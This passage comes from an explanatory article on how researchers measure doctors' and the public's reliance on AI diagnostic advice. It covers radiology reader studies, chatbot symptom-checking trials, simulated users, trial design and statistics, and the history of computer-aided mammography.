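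The readers may instead have simply become less willing to call women back in the second round, which would explain why they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Eye-tracking somewhat supports the idea that the AI made them less watchful, because they fixed their gaze slightly less often on the cancers it had missed (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without AI). A stronger test would have given half the readers the AI in the first round.

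An AI's real errors tend to fall on cases that are also hard for people. Even without AI, Taib's readers misjudged most of the women for whom the AI raised a false alarm, so a high error rate on such cases does not by itself show over-reliance. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors and randomly assigning people to see correct advice, incorrect advice or no advice on the same case. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's real ones. They are therefore better suited to studying what causes over-reliance, while real errors are better suited to estimating how much harm a particular product will do.

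### Why accurate advice may not help

Agarwal and colleagues tested how predictions from an AI image classifier published in 2019 affected 227 radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability that a patient had each of several conditions, and the researchers compared their estimates with the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the patient's clinical history improved it by 4%.

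The average effect combined gains in some cases with losses in others. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a confident prediction that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. AI also improved their performance when they were unsure and worsened it when they were confident that nothing was wrong.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine two opinions. It uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that a patient has the condition:

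log-odds after advice = d × own log-odds + b × evidence added by the AI

Someone who combined the information perfectly would have a d and a b of 1. The radiologists' d was close to 1, but their b was lower, so they gave the AI's evidence too little weight. This mistake alone could not make them worse off, because they would still adjust their assessments in the right direction, but by too little.

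The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the chance at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow. This adds no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 30%. A radiologist who counted the AI's opinion as independent evidence would raise the estimate to 62%. Even giving it half weight would raise the estimate to 46%. People can therefore give an AI's advice too little weight in general and still be misled by it in particular cases.

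Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, unless training can correct these mistakes. Combining the two perfectly would have given an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, so radiologists could have gained only a little over the AI by using this classifier's output better.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 140 of the radiologists in the same project to see how the size of the AI's errors affected them. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the correct probability, on a 0–100 scale, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When the prediction was off by more than 80 points, it increased their error by 17 points. The first estimate is based on 176,130 readings and the second on 371, so even a very large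 experiment with ordinary cases has little data on the worst AI errors.

Rejecting correct AI advice can do as much harm as following incorrect advice. In a breast-screening trial of 54,991 women, described in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, radiologists discussed each flagged mammogram before deciding whether to call the woman back. They called back 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, and 22% of those called back had cancer. For women flagged only by one radiologist, the figures were 14.2% and 3.4%. The radiologists therefore detected about 10 cancers per 1,000 women flagged only by the AI and about 5 per 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist, even though they acted on the AI's flags a third as often. Finding out how many cancers they wrongly dismissed requires knowing which of the women they did not call back later developed symptoms.

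### Doctors and language models

Under-reliance is harder to identify with a language model because the user can ask it questions. In late 2023, for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and graders scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

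The trial doesn't show whether the physicians ignored good advice from GPT-4 or never received it. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they used a prompt they had refined and pasted in each case in full, while the physicians wrote their own questions. The physicians also gave only a final answer, so nobody could tabulate what they changed after reading GPT-4's advice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to score each answer GPT-4 gave the physicians and compare it with the physicians' opinions before and after reading it.

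Researchers soon tried to close the gap by changing how the model worked with doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a randomized trial of a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested spoken consultations in which an AI made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient, and it reports a sign of over-reliance. It also cites work suggesting that language models help more when doctors have been trained in AI or when the model is built into a collaborative process.

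Two trials examined whether training physicians in AI is enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that randomly assigned physicians to receive either error-free or partly wrong advice, which they could choose whether to consult. Its successor, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomized 72 AI-trained physicians to test a warning system that told them how accurate the model generally was and colour-coded each recommendation by confidence. The trial's sponsor, Lahore University of Management Sciences, registered it as using ChatGPT-5.1.

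Everyone in both trials had training, so measuring how much it helped would require a trial that randomly assigns the training. The warning system also needs testing on correct advice, because a warning that made physicians distrust all AI advice would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

The format of a model's explanation can also affect how doctors use its advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists explanations in different formats. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of the experiment, step-by-step reasoning produced the most accurate diagnoses and helped radiologists judge when to rely on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

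Showing people a model's reasoning does not always help them spot its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians who saw a misleading answer often did no better than before, or did worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not correct this. Physicians may find it hard to fault a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis if they have seldom seen the disease. Researchers should therefore test explanations separately for correct and incorrect advice, and on cases that participants find difficult.

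### Who gains and who is misled

Many researchers expect novices to gain most from AI because they have the most room to improve. Others worry that novices are least able to tell when the AI is wrong. Both could be true, since a person who follows advice more readily will gain more from correct advice and lose more from incorrect advice.

Zhao and colleagues provide some support for the first view. They took individual readers' results from 13 of the cancer-imaging studies in their review and grouped them by the readers' years of experience.

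| Experience | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 62% | 77% | 88% | 91% |
| 5 to 9 years | 63% | 77% | 79% | 89% |
| 10 years or more | 77% | 85% | 88% | 93% |

With AI, the least experienced readers caught as many cancers as the most experienced did without it, but the middle group gained most when sensitivity and specificity are considered together. The rows draw on different studies, many of which had only one reader at a given level, so differences in the cancers or the software may explain some of the variation. Zhao and colleagues report the same interval for assisted sensitivity, 67% to 84%, for both of the less experienced groups, which may be a copying error.

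Other evidence on gains from AI assistance is mixed. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), Pesapane describes a study in which AI brought general radiologists' detection of breast cancer closer to that of specialists. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 review of studies of three-dimensional breast scans, found no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, another 2026 review, found that juniors using AI still did worse than seniors using it, after adjusting for the type of scan.

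The evidence that novices are more easily misled is more consistent, though the experiments are small. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' judgments of brain scans with and without AI, including scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers judged those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it.

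| Response to wrong advice | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong BI-RADS score after a wrong suggestion (Dratsch and colleagues) | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| Followed an altered recommendation shown first (AuntMinnieEurope) | 42% | 37% | 30% |
| Fall in scans called unremarkable after a false mark (aneurysm study) | 40 points | 13 points | 0 points |

The second row comes from two radiologists at each level, and the first and last levels differ by only 7 readings out of 60. The aneurysm study is the best evidence here that experience protects against wrong advice, because only it compares readers with their own unaided judgments, but the wrong advice it tested was false alarms. The British readers who missed more cancers with AI were highly experienced, which suggests that people find it easier to dismiss a false mark than to keep searching when there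 is no mark.

Yu and colleagues found that none of three factors, years of experience, specializing in chest imaging, or previous use of AI, predicted how much a radiologist gained overall from AI advice. This may not contradict the smaller experiments, because the study measured the net effect of mostly accurate advice. If novices gain more from correct advice but also lose more from incorrect advice, the two differences can cancel out.

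Overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, with 30% of suggestions wrong, the very experienced radiologists would score 71% overall and the inexperienced 62%. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and each group responded to correct and incorrect advice as before, the scores would be 80% and 77%. A more accurate AI therefore narrows the gap between novices and experts even if novices get no better at spotting its mistakes.

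Classifying people by measured skill instead of experience can make AI seem to help weaker people and harm stronger ones even when it has no effect. Suppose two radiologists are both 80% accurate in the long run, but in a short test one scores 74% and the other 86% by chance. If they then use an AI that has no effect, both will average about 80%, so the AI will seem to have raised the first radiologist's accuracy by 6 points and lowered the second's by 6. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by using one set of cases to measure skill and another to measure the benefit of AI. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists appeared to gain significantly more. With separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant, and the radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

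Small trials can also miss a real difference between novices and experts. If half the participants are novices and half are experts, the margin of error for the difference between their gains is twice the margin for the overall gain. A trial therefore needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference as large as the overall gain as it needs to detect the overall gain itself. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 raised trainees' scores by an estimated 3 points and qualified physicians' scores by 0.5, but the margin of error for that 2.5-point difference is about 12 points. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its comparison of intermediate and senior doctors, which included only 42 physicians.

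## Running a stratified trial with members of the public

A person who asks a chatbot about an illness decides which symptoms to mention, which suggestions to believe and what to do next. The UK trial by Bean and colleagues is useful to follow step by step because they published the conversations as well as the scores.

### Writing the scenarios and recruiting participants

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider. Every condition they listed counted as relevant. Each scenario included irrelevant details, so participants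 had to work out what mattered, as patients do.

After three small pilots, the researchers rewrote the scenarios to address the participant as "you". They then recruited 1,298 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paid each £2.25. They randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, and the researchers kept recruiting until each of the four groups had given 600 responses.

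Some people leave any trial early, which biases the result if one group loses more of its weaker participants than another. Here 101 people dropped out after starting their task: 26, 30 and 25 from the three chatbot groups and 20 from the control group. These numbers are too similar to suggest a problem. The researchers also replaced 98 people whose chatbot had failed to respond. That makes sense if the trial's own software caused the failure, but if a chatbot often fails in normal use, the trial should count those failures against it.

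### What the participants got right

When given each scenario in full, the models chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in under 44.2%. The gap was much wider for naming a relevant condition, which the models did in 94.9% of cases and people using them did in under 34.5%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, which is possible because someone with a sudden headache and a stiff neck can decide to go to hospital without knowing what is wrong.

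The 60-point gap between the models and their users in identifying conditions is the best-known result, but it may overstate what users lost. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when asked directly, part of the gap comes from the scoring. The gap in choosing an action, where models and users each gave a single answer, was about 12 points. It matters more for realized harm because a patient's care depends on where they go.

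Bean and colleagues reported overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately, because staying at home with a bleed around the brain is far more dangerous than going to hospital with a cold. All four groups tended to underestimate urgency.

Chatbot users in the trial often chose badly, but so did people using their usual sources. The trial did not show that chatbots made those choices worse, or that they were harmless. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error for the difference between one chatbot and the control group is about 5.6 percentage points, so a chatbot could have improved or worsened decisions by several points without the trial detecting it. These results support a narrower conclusion than the warning from Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model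 about symptoms "can be dangerous".

### Finding where the help was lost

Unlike the final scores, the conversations can show whether users left out symptoms, the chatbots gave poor advice or users ignored good advice. Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a user |
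|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In 100 average cases, the models would name a relevant condition about 95 times if given the full scenario, but only about 69 times in conversation with users. Users then included a relevant condition in their final answers fewer than 35 times. That is a drop of about 26 cases during the conversation and at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer.

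To see why, the researchers read 30 random conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. They recorded whether the user's first message contained enough information, whether the whole conversation did, whether the model's suggestions were accurate and whether the user followed them. In 16 of the 30, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the user added symptoms later. One user with gallstones never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

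In two conversations about the bleed around the brain, both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) quotes Bean's comment on the pair: "Very, very small words make very big differences." But the difference was medically important, because only the second user mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about this, and GPT-4o could have asked too, or sent both users to hospital because of their other symptoms.

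The second loss arises partly because users struggle to choose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so users did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

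Researchers who judge conversations by hand need written rules and at least two people applying them. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters scored the chatbots' communication skills in twelve of the trial's conversations, without knowing which model was used or whether the user had chosen correctly. When one chatbot failed to respond, one rater saw a technical fault and the other saw "hostile" behaviour. The researchers had picked the longest conversations for two scenarios, so the scores may not reflect typical conversations.

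Transcripts can suggest causes but can't prove them, because people who write vague messages may also be worse at using the replies. A further trial could randomly assign some participants to a chatbot that already has the whole scenario. Any remaining gap in performance between the chatbot and its users would come from how they read and used its advice.

### Exam questions and simulated users

A trial with people takes longer than a test of the model alone, so developers would like a substitute. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first was a set of 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were almost unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about a condition while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario.

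The second substitute was a *simulated user*, a language model that plays a person. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each chatbot. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants. They were also much too alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

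The simulation was little help in identifying which scenarios cause trouble, a use it could have had even though its scores were too high. For GPT-4o, when simulated users scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people chose the right action only about 10 points more often. For naming conditions, the simulated scores did not predict the human ones at all.

Studies outside medicine have found similar faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through the tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service AI agents. The simulators were too cooperative and seldom showed frustration or ambiguity, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people from the United States, India, Kenya and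 Nigeria. Tests with simulators overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the bias. The simulators were worst at standing in for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

The best evidence in favour of simulation comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. When researchers gave the simulators profiles of real users, including their background and writing style, the simulators' ratings of AI assistants had a correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings. That is high enough to help a developer choose which of several versions to test further, but it leaves about half the variation in the rankings unexplained. A simulator that works for tutoring might also fail at playing a patient who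 doesn't know which symptom matters. Some researchers now train simulators on records of human conversations instead of just instructing a model to play a role, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes.

Simulating participants saves less money than it might seem to. Bean and colleagues paid the 1,298 participants in their final sample £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more, and a simulated trial needs most of that time too.

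### Would real patients do better?

None of the participants was ill, so they had little reason to worry about a wrong answer and could describe only the symptoms in the text. A real patient can press on the sore place and say whether it hurts more. Real patients will probably also try harder, but they may be frightened or in pain. Low effort would lower the control group's scores too, so it should distort the comparison between groups less than it distorts the scores themselves. It might still lower the scores of chatbot users more, because a conversation takes more work than a quick search.

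*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from people with real symptoms. The study randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four questioned the user before settling on a diagnosis. An answer counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. Among people who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the four versions that asked questions averaged about 28% higher accuracy.

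Real patients therefore seem to leave out important information too, and a chatbot can recover some of it by asking. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that members of the public appreciated such questions even when they delayed the answer. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users then believed or did. Their results are therefore relevant to the 26 answers lost during Bean and colleagues' conversations, but not to the 34 or more lost afterwards. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis, and people who see a doctor may differ from those who recover at home.

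Xi (2026), writing for the website 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a more encouraging study by Cotte and colleagues, which examined patients' intentions and the care they actually sought after using an AI symptom checker. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Changes after using a tool are weaker evidence of its effect than a comparison with a randomly assigned group, because people may reconsider on their own. A dedicated symptom checker may also work differently from a general chatbot. Still, the study shows that researchers can follow real patients instead of relying on role-play.

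People who take paid surveys online may rush, and they are probably more comfortable with computers than the average patient, which should have helped the participants use a chatbot. Researchers can instead use a panel whose members they select, so that nobody can volunteer. *LLMs for health* (2026) describes an experiment on attitudes to health chatbots that used such a panel in the Netherlands. The panel was drawn at random from the population register, but only members who had answered an earlier survey about AI could take part in the experiment.

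The most serious objection is the age of the models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. The researchers call their results a lower bound on what models can do, but doubt that better medical knowledge alone would help users. Newer chatbots may well close part of the gap, particularly if they ask more questions, but tests of the models alone can't settle this. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, without users, and found that newer versions gave no better advice overall about where to seek care. Even the newest model it tested is well behind the current ones. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a newer health chatbot on 60 written cases, also without users.

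No trial of this design with 2026 models appears to have been published. The nearest successor is a larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The trial is complete, but its registry entry gives no results. Its 6,360 participants each read one of 48 short cases, answered unaided, then consulted either the Chinese AI model DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again.

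The Chinese trial excludes people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. A careless participant who took four minutes would therefore be counted in the search group but not in the DeepSeek group, which could make DeepSeek look better than it is. Other researchers can easily avoid this risk if their main analysis includes everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they used the tool properly.

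The control group in a repeat of the UK trial would also behave differently, even with the same instructions. In 2024, AI summaries were still uncommon in search results. People told to use "whatever they normally use" today will often read one or open a chatbot, so the trial would measure the value of a particular chatbot compared with the AI people already have.

### Stratified sampling and stratified randomization

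Bean and colleagues used stratification to make each of their four groups resemble the UK's adult population. "Stratification" refers to two techniques with different purposes, and a trial can use either or both.

*Stratified sampling* controls who enters the trial. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's intended users are over 65, but only 5% of a website's volunteers are. Suppose also that the chatbot improves younger people's decisions by 10 percentage points and worsens older people's by 5. Its average effect on the intended users is a gain of 7 points, but a trial that accepts volunteers regardless of age would measure a gain of about 9. Recruiting 20% of participants from the over-65s corrects this if the older people who volunteer online respond to the chatbot as other older people do.

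In *stratified randomization*, researchers sort the participants, for example into people with and without medical training, and then randomly assign half of each set to the chatbot. Suppose 20 of 100 participants have medical training, and they choose correctly 80% of the time while the rest do so 40% of the time. Simple randomization will put at least 13 of the 20 in the same group about one time in five. With a 13–7 split, the group with 13 would score 4.8 percentage points higher even if the chatbot had no effect. In a trial of 1,200 people, such imbalances typically shift the result by only about 1 point, so stratified randomization matters most in small trials.

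Demographics are the natural choice for stratifying the sample because official statistics give each group's share of the population. For stratifying the randomization, expertise and experience with AI are often better choices because they are more likely to affect how well people do the task. Researchers have to measure both before the trial starts, since an hour with a chatbot may change how people rate their own experience. The measure also has to distinguish between participants. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 65 of the 68 students had used a language model before, so asking whether they had ever used one would have put almost all of them in the same group. Asking how often they used one, or giving them a short practical test, would work better.

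The same trial illustrates why different levels of expertise should be compared within a single study. Students gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% of the time without it. The qualified physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial gained almost nothing, and members of the UK public named fewer relevant conditions with a chatbot than without one. The cases differed as well as the people, so these results can't establish that people with some medical training benefit most. On one of the rheumatology cases, none of the students without the model got the diagnosis right, which left unusual room for improvement. To find out who gains most, researchers would have to give the same cases and the same model to students, physicians and members of the public.

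Researchers can't stratify by every characteristic. Four age bands, two sexes, three levels of medical training and three levels of AI experience make 72 combinations, which leaves about four people per combination in a group of 300. It is usually better to stratify by the two or three characteristics that matter most, record the others and adjust for them in the analysis.

### How many people a comparison between groups needs

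Stratification makes it possible to compare, say, novices with experienced users, but doesn't make the comparison precise. Suppose N people take part, half with a chatbot and half without, and individual scores have variance σ². Each half's average has a variance of σ²/(N/2), and the variance of the difference between them is the sum:

variance of the overall effect = 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N

Now suppose half the participants are novices and half are experienced. The effect among novices comes from only N/2 people, so its variance is twice as large, 8σ²/N. The same is true of the effect among experienced users. Subtracting one from the other adds their variances:

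variance of the difference between the two effects = 8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

This is four times the variance of the overall effect, so a trial needs four times as many people to estimate the difference just as precisely. If the difference is only half as large as the overall effect, the estimate must also be twice as precise. That multiplies the number of people by four again, to sixteen times as many in all.

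The table shows how many people a trial needs for 80% power when each person answers one scenario, about half of all answers are right, and the chatbot raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on average.

| Question | Size of the difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot help overall? | 10 points | 780 |
| Do novices gain more, if they gain 15 points and experienced users 5? | 10 points | 3,100 |
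| Do novices gain more, if they gain 12.5 points and experienced users 7.5? | 5 points | 12,500 |

These figures assume subgroups of equal size. If only a tenth of the participants were novices, the trial would need nearly three times as many people. Researchers who care about a small group should therefore overrepresent it in the sample, then weight the results to match the population when they calculate the overall effect.

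Bean and colleagues chose their sample size to cover the UK's demographic groups, not to compare them. The margin of error for one chatbot's effect on the choice of action was 5.6 points, so the margin for the difference between its effects on two equal-sized subgroups would be about 11 points. If the chatbot had helped one half of the population by 5 points and harmed the other half by 5, the trial would probably have missed the difference.

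A trial this size can easily produce a misleading contrast between subgroups. Suppose the chatbot's effect is 12 ± 8 points among novices and 6 ± 8 among experienced users. The first result is significant and the second isn't, so researchers might hastily conclude that the chatbot helps only novices. But the difference between the two effects is 6 ± 11 points, which is too uncertain to show that they differ. Researchers should test the difference itself and name in advance the few subgroups they intend to compare.

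### Several answers from each person

The 600 responses from each of Bean and colleagues' groups came from between 301 and 343 people, but the statistical tests treated them as 600 independent results. Two answers from one person resemble each other, since someone who describes symptoms badly in the first scenario will probably do so in the second. Statisticians call this *clustering*. If each person gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of r, the responses are worth

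number of responses ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent ones. The table applies this to 600 responses with a correlation of 0.2.

| People | Scenarios each | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 600 |
| 300 | 2 | 500 |
| 120 | 5 | 333 |
| 60 | 10 | 214 |

With two scenarios per person, the correct margin of error is about 10% wider than the one that ignores clustering. This doesn't change the UK trial's main finding that the control group was better at naming conditions. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 1.45 to 2.13. Even if each person's two answers had been perfectly correlated, it would have widened only to about 1.34 to 2.31, which still excludes 1. With ten scenarios per person, ignoring clustering would be a serious error. Researchers can avoid it by averaging each person's answers before comparing the groups, or by using a statistical model that allows for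 differences between people.

Responses also cluster by scenario, and here the UK trial is weaker because it had only ten. If a chatbot's true effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over ten scenarios has a standard error of 3.2 points as an estimate of the effect on similar scenarios in general. Recruiting more people does not reduce this error. Combined with the uncertainty from the participants, it raises the margin of error from 5.6 points to more than 8. Spreading the same 600 responses per group over 48 scenarios, as many as the Chinese trial used, would lower the margin to about 6.3.

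## Measuring outcomes after AI enters real use

In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that US public insurance was paying for CAD by 2002 and that radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008. Reader studies had made it look useful. For example, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested 19 radiologists on mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had received a clear result but were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. With CAD, the radiologists flagged 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also called back 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%.

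Two large studies of ordinary practice did not find the expected benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. Joshua Fenton's study, described in AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (2007), covered 222,135 women at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities started using CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare their results before and after. Constance Lehman's study, described in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015), compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it.

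| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

After the seven facilities in Fenton's study adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), biopsies rose by 20%, but radiologists found almost no additional cancers. Lehman's team found that CAD improved neither sensitivity nor specificity, and estimated that it cost the US more than $400 million a year. Fenton then called for Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, to stop paying for it.

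One explanation for the disappointing results is that the software makes so many false marks that radiologists may dismiss the useful ones too. About a quarter of the women in the 2003 reader study had cancer. Among 1,000 ordinary women, perhaps five of whom have cancer, the same changes in accuracy would mean an average of 0.5 more cancers found and about 70 more false alarms. Even that gain is optimistic, because every cancer in the study was one that radiologists had already missed. Lehman's team calculated that software that caught one missed cancer per 1,000 women would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

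Radiologists may also have searched less carefully where the software made no mark. In Lehman's study, 107 radiologists read mammograms both with and without CAD. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. But half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the few they read without it may have come from unusual clinics or patients.

Flaws in the studies may explain these results. Nobody assigned CAD at random, so the facilities that bought it could have differed from the rest in ways the researchers didn't measure. Fenton's team also had only 156 cancers from the period after CAD arrived, so the true sensitivity could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%, and a real improvement can't be ruled out. Inexperience with the software is a less convincing explanation, because Lehman's results stayed the same after her team left out each radiologist's first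 year with CAD.

The dispute continued partly because researchers made different comparisons. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized trial from 2008, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers without it. That may be true even if CAD does not help a radiologist who would otherwise read alone, as is usual in the US. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, still expected CAD to become more important, provided its designers improved it.

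### Five designs for studying AI in use

A randomized study before CAD spread across the US could have settled much of this argument. The table lists the main study designs from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What researchers compare | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The AI's hidden output with what staff did and what happened to patients | Assumes that staff would have followed the AI |
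| Before and after | The same clinics before and after they adopt the AI | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Staggered rollout | Clinics that have started using the AI with clinics still waiting for it | Trends over time, because most AI use comes late in the study |
| Randomization by clinic | Clinics assigned to use the AI with clinics assigned to work without it | Chance differences between a small number of clinics |
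| Randomization by person | Patients assigned to care with the AI with patients assigned to care without it | Staff who apply what they learn from the AI to both groups |

Silent running, in which the AI's output is hidden from clinicians, is a sensible first step because the output can't mislead anyone. However, it measures only how accurate the AI alone is on real patients. Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network where Agweyu and colleagues later ran their trial, used silent running to monitor clinicians who had no access to its AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a young adult with chest pain who died after seeing one of these clinicians. The AI had raised several alerts that the clinician could not see.

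That death may not be one the AI would have prevented, because an infant also died in the group with access to the AI, after the AI had recommended oxygen. The researchers could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, which were not reliably visible at that stage.

A before-and-after study measures the effect of the staff's response to the AI, but it also measures the effects of everything else that changed. Suppose a clinic's error rate falls from 10% to 8% after it adopts an AI, while the rate at similar clinics without the AI falls from 10% to 9%. The AI accounts for at most about 1 of the 2 points. Even comparing the clinic with similar ones fails if it adopted the AI because of an unusually bad year, since its error rate would probably have fallen anyway.

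In a staggered rollout, researchers can choose at random which clinics start first, and every clinic eventually gets the AI. Suppose four clinics start one at a time, in months 2 through 5 of a five-month study, and errors fall by 1 point a month everywhere for unrelated reasons. The months with AI come, on average, two months later than the months without it, so simply comparing the two averages would make a useless AI appear to cut errors by 2 points. Comparing clinics within the same month removes this bias.

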